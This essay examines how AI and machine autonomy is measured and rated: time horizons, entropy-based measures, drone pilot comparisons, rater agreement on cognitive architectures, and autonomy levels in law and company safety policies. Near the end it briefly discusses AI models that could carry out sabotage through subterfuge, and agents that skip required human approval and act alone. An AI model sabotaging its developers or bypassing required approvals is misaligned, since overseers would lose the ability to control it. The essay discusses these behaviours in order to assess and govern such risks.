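These percentages look low compared with the latest time horizons. If agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50% horizon on OpenAI's research is probably less than four hours, while METR's tests put GPT-6 Astra's at about a working week. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at 80% success, where horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Naam concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do in real research.

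The gap is a good reason not to read a benchmark horizon as a forecast for a particular workplace. Both measurements could still be right, because they define an "hour" differently. METR times people who are new to a task and have clear instructions, and notes that they probably need longer than professionals who know the project. OpenAI estimates the human effort for work inside an existing project, where much of the relevant knowledge may never have been written down. A task that takes an insider two hours might take a newcomer a day. An hour on METR's scale therefore represents less difficulty than an hour on OpenAI's, which would account for at least part of the gap.

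### How far a system determines its own next state

Usage logs and task scores count human help or completed work. Information theory offers a measure that needs neither. Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, start from the idea that an autonomous system's next state should depend on its own present state and not only on its surroundings. If Sₙ is the state of the system at step n and Eₙ is the state of its environment, their first measure is

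A = H(Sₙ₊₁ | Eₙ, Eₙ₋₁, …) − H(Sₙ₊₁ | Sₙ, Eₙ, Eₙ₋₁, …).

H is entropy, in bits. The first term is an observer's uncertainty about the system's next state when the observer knows only the environment's history. The second is the uncertainty that remains when the observer also knows the system's present state. The difference is what the system contributes. For a system that fully controls its environment, the recommended measure omits the environment's history from both terms.

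A toy example is a lamp that is either on or off, in a room that is light or dark at random each minute, with equal probability. The lamp is equally likely to start on or off.

| Rule for the lamp's next state | A, given the room's history | A, ignoring the room |
|---|---|---|
| On if the room is dark, off if it is light | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Always the opposite of its present state | 1 bit | 1 bit |
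| On or off at random | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Changes if the room is dark, stays the same if it is light | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The first lamp gets zero because the room determines everything it does, which matches the usual view that a simple thermostat isn't autonomous. The random lamp also gets zero because, although it is independent of the room, it doesn't determine its own behaviour. In the last row, the next state depends on the lamp and the room in combination, so neither version of the formula can isolate the lamp's contribution. Bertschinger and colleagues acknowledge that such combinations remain a problem for their approach.

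A more basic limitation is that the formula measures self-determination but not whether the system achieves anything. The lamp in the second row, which blinks forever, gets the highest possible score for a two-state system, although it has no goal and could not cope with anything unforeseen.

In *Measuring Autonomy and Emergence via Granger Causality*, Seth (2010) developed a related measure that is easier to apply to recorded data. An analyst predicts a variable from the past of its environment, then predicts it again with the variable's own past included. The measure is the logarithm of the first prediction's error variance divided by the second's. If adding the variable's past reduces the error variance from 4 to 1, the result is ln 4, or about 1.4. If it makes no difference, the result is zero. A well-insulated water tank would score high on this measure because its temperature an hour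 ago closely predicts its temperature now.

*Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) compared several candidate measures on small simulated agents. The agents had evolved to solve one of two versions of a navigation task, only one of which required memory. Because each evolved separately, successful agents had different internal structures. This made it possible to distinguish measures that vary with an agent's behaviour and the demands of its task from those that vary with its internal structure. Wang's systems A and B, which behave identically but store a rule in different places, should score the same on the first kind of measure but might not on the second. Comparing scores can't determine which kind measures autonomy, because that depends on how autonomy is defined.

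These formulas also require a boundary between system and environment. Suppose a language-model agent's only lasting memory is a file of notes. It gets zero if the notes belong to the environment, because the model then contributes nothing from its own past, but it can get a high score if they belong to the agent. To calculate that score, an analyst would first have to reduce the notes to a few variables, because even one page has more possible states than anyone could observe, whereas the lamp has only two. The result would depend on which variables the analyst chose.

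### How a machine compares with a human pilot

Young proposed measuring a drone against people who do the same job. In one version of his test, the drone's software and human pilots fly the same simulated missions. Evaluators compare their success rates and score how well the aircraft handles, the way test pilots score crewed aircraft. The drone passes if its overall results are at least as good as the pilots'.

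The other version is closer to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine passes if its conversation is indistinguishable from a person's. An expert observer watches each part of a mission, such as takeoff, flying between waypoints and landing, and judges whether a person or a machine is flying. The observer can also cause failures or change the flight plan. The drone passes if the observer attributes most parts to a human pilot.

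The two versions can disagree. A drone that holds its course more steadily than any human pilot would do very well in the first, but its steadiness might reveal that it is a machine in the second. The first version seems better for comparing autonomy, since drones don't need to make human mistakes. But the observer's power to cause failures is worth keeping, because a plain autopilot may match a pilot as long as nothing unexpected happens.

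Young thinks a drone should get a graded score, not just a pass or fail. The simplest score would be the drone's success rate divided by the pilots', so it would depend on how good the pilots are. A drone that succeeds in 72% of missions would score 0.9 against pilots who succeed in 80%, but 0.8 against pilots who succeed in 90%. Evaluators could use the same pilots for every drone, but a laboratory with different pilots would still get different scores.

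The comparison also doesn't count human help. A drone that only partly flies itself can pass, so two drones might get the same score even if one needs an operator for every landing. Young had earlier defined a separate level of autonomy by the ground operator's workload, and a buyer would want to see both numbers.

### When two measures disagree

Anthropic compares the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code, about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, nearly five hours. It warns that the two are not directly comparable. METR's test has no human interaction or real consequences, whereas in Claude Code the agent pauses for feedback and users interrupt it. METR's figure also measures how long a person would need to do the task, while Anthropic's measures how long the agent ran.

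Yet Anthropic also concludes that the two measurements suggest people give models less latitude than the models can handle. The gap between five hours and 42 minutes is not evidence for this, because an agent that worked seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, and there might then be no gap. The smooth growth in turn length is better evidence. If turns kept getting longer between model releases, users had probably not been using everything the existing models could do.

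Measures of capability already rank real models in opposite orders. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record on an index of mathematics benchmarks but scored 164 on the software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 with 167. The same can happen with autonomy. Suppose a company uses two agents:

- The coding agent gets ten tasks, each of which would take a person six hours. It works on each for 40 minutes. It finishes five without help, and a developer steps in once on each of the others.
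- The invoice agent gets ten overnight batches of 200 invoices. A person would need three minutes per invoice, and so does the agent, so a batch takes ten hours. It finishes four batches without help, and the other six need two interventions each.

| Measure | Coding agent | Invoice agent | More autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task completed half the time | 6 hours | 30 minutes, by assumption | Coding agent |
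| Longest run without a stop | 40 minutes | 10 hours | Invoice agent |
| Assignments finished without help | 50% | 40% | Coding agent |
| Interventions per assignment | 0.5 | 1.2 | Coding agent |
| Interventions per hour of running | 0.75 | 0.12 | Invoice agent |

A batch of invoices is one long run by clock time, but it doesn't count as a ten-hour task in the first row. Similarly, METR wouldn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on the separate problems at once.

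The last two rows count the same interventions but give different results because one divides them by assignments and the other by hours. Both are valid. A manager who wants to know how many agents one employee can look after needs the rate per hour, which suggests about six times as many invoice agents as coding agents. A customer waiting for one particular job needs the rate per assignment, which indicates how likely that job is to get stuck.

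### Precision and coverage

For two evaluators to get the same number, the procedure must specify in advance what is part of the system, which tasks count, what counts as help and what to divide by. Each decision makes the number more repeatable but narrows its meaning. "Minutes from the start of a turn until the agent stops" requires almost no judgement to measure, but it doesn't capture how hard the work was or whether it succeeded. Such precision doesn't improve construct validity if readers take the number to measure another kind of autonomy.

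In the same study, Anthropic also had Claude rate the autonomy of individual actions from 1 to 10. To cover more than one product, it used a random sample of 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built. It set no fixed criteria for the levels so that the ratings could reflect considerations nobody had anticipated. Routine checks on the health of computer systems averaged 8.0, and moving containers of metallic sodium around a laboratory averaged 2.9. The ratings cover kinds of work that could not be compared by time alone, but Anthropic treats them as comparative indicators, not precise measurements. Another model or prompt might have given different ratings.

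METR faced the same choice when it added tasks that require judgement. A program can check whether code passes its tests and get the same result every time. But METR's staff had to decide whether a newly designed evaluation was useful, and another group of researchers might have found some of the designs worth using. The new tasks cover more of what research involves, but they need the human raters that a hard metric was supposed to replace.

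An evaluator who needs both breadth and repeatability can report several narrow measures together, such as the time horizon, the share of assignments finished without help and the number of interventions per hour. Like a profile made of plus marks, this profile may not show which of two agents is more autonomous overall. But each entry has a unit, so anyone who doubts it can repeat the measurement.

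## How far an autonomy rating can be trusted

Nobody can repeat a plus mark as they can a count of interventions. But someone who doubts that LIDA deserved 15 marks in 2012 can still check the facts behind them, ask whether other raters would have given a similar total, and look at what happened to the architectures afterwards.

### Facts that the developers disputed

In each cycle, LIDA broadcasts the winning group of data, called a coalition, to the whole system and then selects an action. Thórisson and Helgasson wrote that the availability of resources doesn't affect this processing, since every cycle selects exactly one coalition. In their commentary, Ryan McCall and Stan Franklin agreed that each cycle selects one coalition but said it didn't follow that resources have no effect. Urgency makes a coalition more likely to win, for example, and a timekeeper ends deliberation when its time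 is up. In a recent model of human attention that used LIDA, demanding inputs could also temporarily use up a limited supply of attention.

These examples address only part of the criticism. Time can count as a resource in the 2012 framework, so LIDA does respond to one kind of shortage. But LIDA's limited attention is meant to reproduce a human weakness, and none of the examples shows LIDA adjusting its work to an overloaded processor. "Some" still seems a fair rating for resource management, although the explanation beside it is too broad.

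The correction about time is more damaging. In their 2012 review, Thórisson and Helgasson treated LIDA's "ticks" as operating cycles and concluded that time has no influence on the control mechanisms. McCall and Franklin explained that ticks are only the small steps into which the software divides time, and that one cycle might take 300 of them. They added that a timer can start a new competition if too long passes without a broadcast. Time therefore influences a central mechanism, and the mark for real-time operation should probably go up. The 2011 paper they cited for a full account of ticks was already in the review's list of references.

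McCall and Franklin also wrote that LIDA is "in no sense symbolic", although the review describes it as having both symbolic and sub-symbolic learning. LIDA could lose a mark with this correction, because the review counts having both kinds of learning as a strength of Soar. But the correction may concern only the label, since McCall and Franklin found "sub-symbolic" a little misleading too.

Pei Wang called the description of NARS fairly accurate, but pointed out that it mostly covered an old version, from his 2006 book. He wrote that newer work had addressed most of the criticisms:

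| Dimension | Criticism of NARS in 2012 | The newer version, according to Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time operation | Represents time only relatively | Has an internal clock that counts inference steps, and can consult outside clocks |
| Resource management | Users set the initial priority of tasks | Can set the priority itself and treat the user's value as a recommendation |
| Learning | Poorly suited to physical skills | Has an interface for sensors and actuators |
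| Meta-learning | Learning and control mechanisms are fixed | Can learn strategies for regulating itself, but still can't permanently change its rules |

Any of these changes could raise a mark, though the case is weakest for meta-learning because the fixed rules remain. NARS and LIDA were each two marks behind Ikon Flux, so either would tie with it by gaining two marks and pass it by gaining three. First place in the 2012 ranking therefore depends partly on facts that the developers disputed.

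In their reply, Thórisson and Helgasson thanked McCall and Franklin for the clarifications and Wang for the explanations, but changed no marks. They had a good reason for this with NARS, since Wang described some of the new features in the future tense, his new book was still in press, and they said they looked forward to demonstrations. That reason doesn't apply to LIDA's ticks, which they had misunderstood in their review.

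### Potential and demonstration

Thórisson and Helgasson's rule requires strong demonstrated results, as well as potential, for the top mark of 5 on a dimension. A score of 4 on all four dimensions would total only 16, so Ikon Flux, which scored 17, must have received the top mark at least once. Yet they write in a footnote to the same table that Ikon Flux's principles "have not yet received rigorous scientific evaluation".

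The raters acknowledge this, and also say that the lack of demonstrations of learning and meta-learning influenced their marks and that a thorough evaluation was still to come, in the project developing Ikon Flux's successor. Ikon Flux had already been used in practice, and it may have shown strong results on one dimension before the whole design was rigorously tested. Still, the raters gave Ikon Flux a top mark before its evaluation, while NARS needed demonstrations before its marks could rise.

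Two ratings per dimension would have been clearer, one for what a design should make possible and one for what people have observed the system do. Ikon Flux would probably have kept its rank on the first but dropped on the second.

*A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) set a minimum standard of evidence. It listed 195 architectures from 17 sources, including the 2012 review, from which it took only names and not marks. It then kept only implemented architectures with at least one practical application and several peer-reviewed publications, which left 84. These include seven of the nine architectures from the 2012 review, among them ACT-R, which had the lowest total mark. Ikon Flux, which had the highest, and AKIRA were left out. Ikon Flux's exclusion shows that its record was too thin for the survey, not that its design was poor.

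### Whether other raters would agree

Thórisson and Helgasson published one joint set of marks, so nobody can calculate how closely two raters would have agreed. The closest evidence comes from ratings of other systems, and interpreting it requires some statistical care.

Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, has the following formula in *Trace2Eval* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents:

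κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each grade. Suppose two raters each call 80% of agents "highly autonomous" and agree on 80% of cases. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Kappa is therefore 0.12 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.38, much lower than the raw agreement of 80%.

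Cohen's kappa, the version in the formula, requires the same two raters to judge every item. *Measurement Without Validity* notes that hardly any evaluation of AI agents meets this condition, because the judges usually change from item to item. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance but allows more than two raters per item. Alpha can be far lower than the simple rate of agreement. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), people judged whether chatbots displayed various humanlike behaviours. For "agency" they agreed 72% of the time, but alpha was 0.25. For explicit references to a relationship between the user and the AI, they agreed 96% of the time, but alpha was 0.10.

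The second result can occur when a behaviour is rare, although it looks like a mistake. If two raters each mark 2.5% of replies as showing the behaviour, they will agree on about 95% of replies even if they choose which ones to mark at random, because both nearly always answer "no".

Agreement was far higher in *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of how much autonomy software developers would accept from AI. Two researchers independently sorted the answers of 67 developers into levels, with a weighted kappa of 0.94. This measure counts a disagreement of two levels four times as much as a disagreement of one, so one-level disagreements hardly lower it. The researchers were also classifying developers' written preferences, not what a system could do.

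These two studies differ in too many ways to compare strictly, but raters may agree best when the answer is almost explicit in the evidence, and less well when they have to interpret behaviour. The 2012 marks needed more interpretation than the ratings in either study, because a rater had to read papers about a design and estimate how it would do in a jungle where nobody had tried it. Without separate ratings from several people, a difference of one or two marks should carry little weight.

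### Ratings from public documents

The index of 30 agents by Staufer and colleagues resembles the 2012 review more closely, because its raters also worked from documents without testing the systems. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, and at least one other person reviewed every entry. They found discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 entries (2.7%) and settled them by discussion.

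The 2.7% rate is low, but it doesn't measure agreement between independent raters. A reviewer who sees the first answer may accept it even if they would have chosen a different one on their own. Many of the fields also record simple facts, such as a release date or a price. The overall rate could therefore hide much more disagreement about levels of autonomy, which make up only a small part of the index.

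Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, rated 49 robots that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared. They put 42 at level 1, four at level 2 and three at level 3. At level 1 the surgeon directly controls every movement, while at level 3 the robot proposes a plan for the individual patient and carries it out once the surgeon approves. One researcher assessed the documents, and the paper gives no measure of agreement between raters. One changed rating matters when so few robots are above level 1, since moving one robot from level 3 to level 2 would reduce the share at level 3 from 6% to 4%.

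*Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a later review, repeats the percentages without these details. It reports that 86% of cleared robots are at level 1 and 6% at level 3, and gives suturing as an example of what the level 3 robots can do alone. But the three robots that Lee and colleagues placed at level 3 mill bone, take prostate biopsies and extract hair follicles. A reader of the review could conclude that surgeons already have robots that suture patients by themselves.

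### How to make the marks easier to check

Most of these problems are fairly easy to fix. A new version of the 2012 comparison would rate nine architectures on four dimensions, which takes 36 judgements from one rater or 108 from three.

Each mark should come with its evidence: the version of the system, the source, and whether that source describes a plan, a demonstration by the developers or an independent test. Cihon and colleagues did something similar by linking grades to particular settings in an agent's code, which a critic can look up. Staufer and colleagues wrote "none found" where they had no information and "none" only where they had confirmed that a feature was absent. An empty cell in the 2012 table could mean either. Thórisson and Helgasson wrote that it was unclear from the literature whether OSCAR had certain kinds of memory, so "none found" would have been the right entry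 for those.

The raters should have no stake in any of the systems and should finish their ratings before they see one another's. It also helps if the same people rate every system on a given dimension. Staufer and colleagues divided the work this way, by field instead of by agent, so a strict rater was strict with all 30 agents. Besides kappa, the raters could report signed bias, which *Trace2Eval* uses to show whether a judge tends to score above or below an agreed reference. Signed bias would be especially informative for a rater who had helped build one of the systems.

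Developers should then have a chance to reply before publication, and the raters should publish what they changed and why. The raters could easily have dealt with McCall and Franklin's point about ticks at this stage. But many developers may not answer. Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, and 23% responded in some form, but they commented substantively on only four of the 30 agents. More developers had responded to the previous edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), and Staufer and colleagues attribute this to the academic groups it covered. Cognitive architectures mostly come from such groups, so the response might be better for them.

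A reply from a system's designers does not prove what the system can do either. CLARION's designers told Thórisson and Helgasson that it had much more potential for real-time operation than their publications suggested. Raters would have to record this as the developers' claim until somebody demonstrated it. Three raters who read the same paper overstating a system's abilities may all give the same inflated mark, so even perfect agreement would not rule out a shared error.

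### What became of the 2012 forecasts

Ratings of potential are partly predictions. In 2012, Thórisson and Helgasson expected that hand-built architectures, and those with a fixed structure, could not reach human-level autonomy through gradual improvement. They expected more from designs that direct their own growth, such as Ikon Flux.

Its successor, AERA, was built. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) describes it as a system that can analyse and rewrite its own structure, and evaluates a prototype. Operators cannot control such a system directly. They can only give it instructions, which it weighs against its existing knowledge. The promised evaluation therefore took place at least in part, although AERA's own developers carried it out. Researchers later extended AERA and tried it on robot tasks. This is real progress for the approach, but well short of a robot that can look after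 itself in the Amazon. AERA is not among Kotseruba and Tsotsos's 84 architectures.

Soar and ACT-R, with 7 and 6 marks, remained among the best-known architectures. Kotseruba and Tsotsos mention a proposed "standard model of the mind" that draws on both and on a newer architecture, Sigma. Researchers have used Soar to simulate pilots in large military exercises, play board games with a robotic arm and follow instructions in ordinary language. The military simulations in particular are hard to reconcile with the claim that architectures that assume unlimited time or computing power can only handle toy problems. But Kotseruba and Tsotsos wrote in a January 2018 version of their survey that none of the systems they covered was yet capable of full autonomy, so the pessimism about hand-built designs had held up to then.

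Psychologists' continued use of ACT-R is only weak evidence against its low autonomy rating, because its developers mainly want to explain human thought. Brandon Rohrer's commentary describes a show of hands at a 2009 symposium in which about half the audience chose a system that matched human performance but explained nothing about the brain, and about half chose a perfect model of the brain that could do nothing. Those who chose the brain model would not see a low autonomy rating as a failure.

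The biggest change came from large language models with tools and notes, which resemble none of the architectures in the nine rows of Thórisson and Helgasson's 2012 table. Kotseruba and Tsotsos also missed this, still writing in 2018 that deep-learning models showed cognitive abilities only in limited domains.

Language-model agents owe most of their abilities to training, which supports the doubts about hand-building. But the strongest can, without changing their own structure, finish some tasks that would take a person a working week, which counts against the doubts about fixed structures. In their reply to McCall and Franklin, Thórisson and Helgasson saw no alternative to letting a system take charge of its own growth. Developers found an alternative in which people design a training process, run it, and repeat it with a larger or better version. One could call training a form of self-organised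 growth, but it mostly happens before the agent is put to work, whereas Ikon Flux was supposed to keep growing as it operated.

The record is also mixed on Thórisson and Helgasson's view that adding missing functions later is intractable for most complex systems. Developers have added memory, tools and spending limits to language models through the surrounding software, but they have had less success getting models to handle time pressure. In the tests of real-time games described earlier, leading models did far worse when the game kept running while they decided what to do. The 2012 paper criticised Soar for much the same weakness.

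The newer agents also make it doubtful that a mark for an architecture can predict a product's autonomy. Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed use GPT, Claude or Gemini models, yet the agents range from level 1 to level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale. A single product can be at level 1 in ordinary chat and at levels 3 to 5 when it does extended research. An extra row for "GPT" in the 2012 table could not have shown this variation between products and between uses of the same product.

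Thórisson and Helgasson expected the first hints of human-level machines around 2030 or shortly afterwards. They started from an estimate that affordable computers would match the brain's processing power between 2020 and 2025, and allowed for research needing at least ten times that power. They didn't define a "hint", so the forecast is hard to score. An agent that does a week of skilled software work would seem to qualify, which would make their forecast a few years too late.

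Their full standard, the exploration robot, remains out of reach. According to *Defining AI Agents*, a survey from September 2026, no fully autonomous agents are in operation yet. If a robot with a fixed structure learned to survive alone in an unfamiliar jungle, it would refute the 2012 claim that such designs can't meet that standard. Failures so far don't confirm the claim, because a robot that runs on a language model might fail just because it reacts too slowly, whether or not it could rewrite its own structure.

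## Using autonomy ratings to decide on oversight, deployment and legal duties

The US Defense Science Board, which gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, recommended that the Pentagon stop using levels of autonomy. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), covers unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles, vessels and spacecraft. The board was more concerned about what happened when officials used levels to plan and buy vehicles than about raters disagreeing on a vehicle's level. Lawmakers and AI companies have since tied other decisions to autonomy, and ratings suit some of these decisions better than others.

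### The case against levels

An unmanned vehicle performs many functions at once, and people and software share the work differently in each. The division also changes during a mission. A drone may hold its course by itself while a person points its camera, and the operator may also take over the flying when the weather turns bad. As the Defense Science Board points out, such a vehicle can be at several levels of autonomy at the same time, so assigning a single level to the whole mission is misleading.

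The board also thought that levels drew attention to the computer and away from its cooperation with people. The military services had turned levels into roadmaps that set milestones for the functions a vehicle's computer should have. Engineers working towards such a milestone may neglect the displays that show operators what the vehicle is doing. The board blamed this approach for brittle designs that needed extra staff to compensate. These are a task force's observations of existing programmes, so they are better evidence that levels can mislead managers than that levels caused the brittle designs.

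*Coming to Terms* (Newman, 2020), an article for people who build helicopters and similar aircraft, calls levels of autonomy unsound for a different reason. On this view, an aircraft is either supervised for a task or not, and it is autonomous only if it is unsupervised. Supervision requires someone who watches, can intervene and is willing to, so an aircraft is operating autonomously if a person could intervene but isn't watching. The difficulty of the task is irrelevant, so even a modern lift can be autonomous. Because "the developer creates automation, and the user grants autonomy", Newman would keep levels of automation to describe what a machine can do.

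Newman and the board agree that autonomy varies by task and by moment, but they disagree about whether it comes in degrees. The board describes a continuum from human control of every decision to light supervision, while Newman allows no partial autonomy within a task. The continuum seems more realistic. An operator watching one drone and an operator glancing at 20 in turn may both be willing and able to intervene, but the second will notice less. Even if autonomy within each task were all or nothing, people could still rank aircraft by their overall autonomy. A drone that its users trust to take off, navigate and land unsupervised is more autonomous than one they trust only to navigate.

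### What levels can still do

Neither argument rules out assigning a level to one function at one moment. The board says that Sheridan's scale was originally a set of terms for describing how a person and a machine are interacting at a given time, and that later users misread it as a way to rank whole vehicles.

A shared vocabulary of autonomy levels can prevent accidents by making clear when a system will act without approval. On a scale where a level 5 drone waits for approval before landing and a level 6 drone lands unless somebody objects in time, an operator who mistakes level 6 for level 5 may walk away from a drone that is about to land. Levels can also assign duties. On the SAE scale, for example, the step from level 3 to level 4 changes who has to deal with a failure.

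The board proposes replacing autonomy levels with a set of questions for designers. Designers should decide which functions to give to people or computers at each level of command and in each phase of a mission, and consider five trade-offs, such as precise results in familiar situations against resilience in unfamiliar ones. These questions are more useful than a level for designing a drone, but less useful to an official who must give a yes-or-no answer on whether the finished drone may fly over a town without a pilot watching.

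### Orders, thresholds and amounts

A coastguard choosing between two drone models for the same patrol only needs to rank them by how much help they need. The aviation authority needs a threshold, because it has to know whether the chosen model is safe enough to fly unwatched, and even the higher-ranked model may not be.

To decide how many operators to hire, the coastguard also needs to know how much operator time each drone requires, which a rating such as "level 4" does not include. If each drone needs three interventions an hour and each intervention takes four minutes, a drone uses 12 minutes of an operator's time per hour. One operator could then look after at most five drones, and fewer in practice because two drones may need help at once.

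A numerical measure of autonomy can also be used to rank systems and, once someone has chosen a cut-off, to separate those above it from those below. But it has to measure what the decision depends on. For example, a low rate of human interventions per hour would not justify letting a drone fly unsupervised if it rarely asks for help and often crashes.

### A minimum without a scale

The EU's AI Act applies only to AI systems, which it defines partly as systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The definition doesn't list any levels. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat the phrase as a minimum requirement, which a system meets if it has "some reasonable degree of independence of actions".

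The guidelines set a very low minimum for autonomy. They describe two extremes, systems in which people operate every function manually and systems that need no human involvement, and exclude only the first. A program that produces a recommendation after a person enters data qualifies, because nobody specified that exact recommendation. A coding agent would therefore qualify whether its user approves every action or none.

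The Act's autonomy requirement sets a threshold for deciding which systems it covers, but hardly any software that people would call AI falls below it. Another part of the definition, the ability to infer how to produce outputs, excludes more software. It rules out programs that only carry out rules written by people, which is probably why a simple thermostat falls outside the Act. The Commission treats learning after deployment as separate and optional, so the Act doesn't require an autonomous system to learn, whereas Thórisson and Helgasson do.

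The European Commission also wants providers to consider a system's level of autonomy when they plan human oversight. To do this, providers need at least a way to rank systems from less to more autonomous. For example, the provider of a tool that screens job applicants should know whether a new version leaves people less control than the old one. The Commission's guidelines give no steps between the two extremes, so the provider has to find its own way to compare the versions. It could start by recording which decisions take effect before anyone can stop them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

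Singapore's framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, describes agents in similarly open terms. As quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026), it describes agents as usually having "some degree of independent planning and action taking" and states that there is no consensus on what an agent is.

### Who answers for the driving

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is more specific. It defines a vehicle as travelling autonomously if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. This is similar to Newman's definition because it is a yes-or-no test that depends on supervision.

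To authorise a vehicle, the government must be satisfied that one of its features lets it travel autonomously, safely and legally in particular locations and circumstances. A car may therefore meet this test on motorways but not in city centres. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the test.

Each authorised feature has one of two modes. In the "user-in-charge" mode, someone in the vehicle is in a position to take control. In the "no-user-in-charge" mode, a licensed operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems on the journey.

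The UK Parliament made a person's criminal liability depend on what the vehicle is doing at each moment. Suppose a car drives itself along a motorway with a user in charge, then issues a "transition demand", which is a request to take over within a set time:

| Stage of the journey | The person's liability for how the car drives |
|---|---|
| The person is driving | Liable as usual |
| The feature is driving | Not liable |
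| The car has asked the person to take over, and there is still time | Not liable |
| Time has run out, and the person has not taken over | Liable, unless the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with the missed handover |
| The person has taken over | Liable, unless the car caused the offence earlier and the person then drove as carefully as one could expect |

The immunity doesn't cover unpaid tolls, for example, and users lose it if they tamper with the car so that it drives itself where it isn't authorised to.

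Authorisation requires a threshold for each set of conditions, whereas liability requires only categories, because a court has to decide who was responsible, not how autonomous the car was. The Act defines these categories directly, without an overall level of autonomy, and so avoids the board's objection that autonomy changes from moment to moment. This approach depends on careful records of which feature was engaged at any time, and a person who claims immunity has to prove that they were the user in charge.

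The categories don't determine how safe a vehicle must be. The Act requires safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. The government published a draft of these principles for consultation in June 2026 (*Automated vehicles*, 2026). The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*), so British courts have not yet shown how well these rules work.

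### A certified ceiling

Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate, a digital document that sets the highest of their five levels at which an agent may operate. A government agency, a nonprofit or a company other than the developer would issue it. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level, and the issuer would run its own private tests. The certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. Giving the agent access to a new database could create new situations where it should ask for approval, so the developer would have to renew the certificate.

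Other developers could use certificates to predict how agents will work together. A group made up only of level 1 agents may all wait for instructions, while a group made up only of level 5 agents may communicate so little that people find it hard to steer.

A ceiling on an agent's autonomy level only requires the levels to be in order, so it doesn't matter that the steps between them have no known size. It is harder to show that an agent stays below the ceiling. In the assisted evaluation that Feng and colleagues propose, an agent that fails alone but succeeds with a user's advice gets level 3. This doesn't show that the agent will wait for advice, and it may go ahead alone and do the job badly.

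The issuer would therefore also have to test whether the agent ever skips a consultation. If the agent has an independent 1% chance of doing so in each task, there is about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that 100 test tasks will reveal no violation. The issuer would need 299 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. It would also have to test the agent in its most permissive mode, or make sure users can't switch to it.

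Even a well-tested ceiling on an agent's autonomy may be a poor guide to how dangerous the agent is. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money by itself (level 5) with one that needs a simple approval first (level 4). The two pose similar risks if the user is likely to approve.

### Thresholds in company safety policies

AI companies' safety policies mostly concern what a model could do, whatever its users allow. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, has a threshold for AI able to "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" what large teams of leading researchers do in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself. Anthropic evaluates only AI research for now, and would consider the threshold met on either of two findings:

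- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which means within a factor of five.
- AI capabilities are advancing, or about to advance, at twice the rate expected without much help from AI and twice the fastest sustained rate seen without it. It must also be plausible that automated research is responsible for much of the increase.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to nine times as much computing power, a year at double the rate is equivalent to 81 times as much (9 × 9). According to its log of changes, Anthropic clarified this part of the policy in April 2026 because readers could have taken it to mean that researchers had become twice as productive, which need not double the rate of progress.

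Both findings are thresholds that depend on amounts that levels of autonomy don't measure. A model could be good enough to replace a research staff even if every copy had to ask permission before acting. Time horizons and the share of tasks that agents finish without help are more relevant, but neither shows when a company could do without its researchers.

Anthropic has found this kind of threshold hard to apply. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already committed to writing a report on the risk of sabotage for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Evaluators can decide when a report is due by comparing the new model with Opus 4.5, which is much easier than judging whether it could replace a research department,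 though they may write some unnecessary reports.

Another of Anthropic's thresholds does mention autonomy. It applies to AI systems that have "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge", are heavily relied on, and have extensive access to sensitive assets. Such systems meet the threshold if they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Because the threshold combines ability with permission, a rating of only one would be insufficient. The same model could meet it when helping to train its successor but not when playing chess.

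OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" cybersecurity capability also refers to human help. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a model at this level as one that, given suitable tools and access, can discover new vulnerabilities and work out how to attack many well-defended systems through them "without a person guiding each step". In August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had reported preliminary evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might meet this threshold. After more evaluations, OpenAI concluded that Astra did, making it the first model to require the stronger safeguards for that level.

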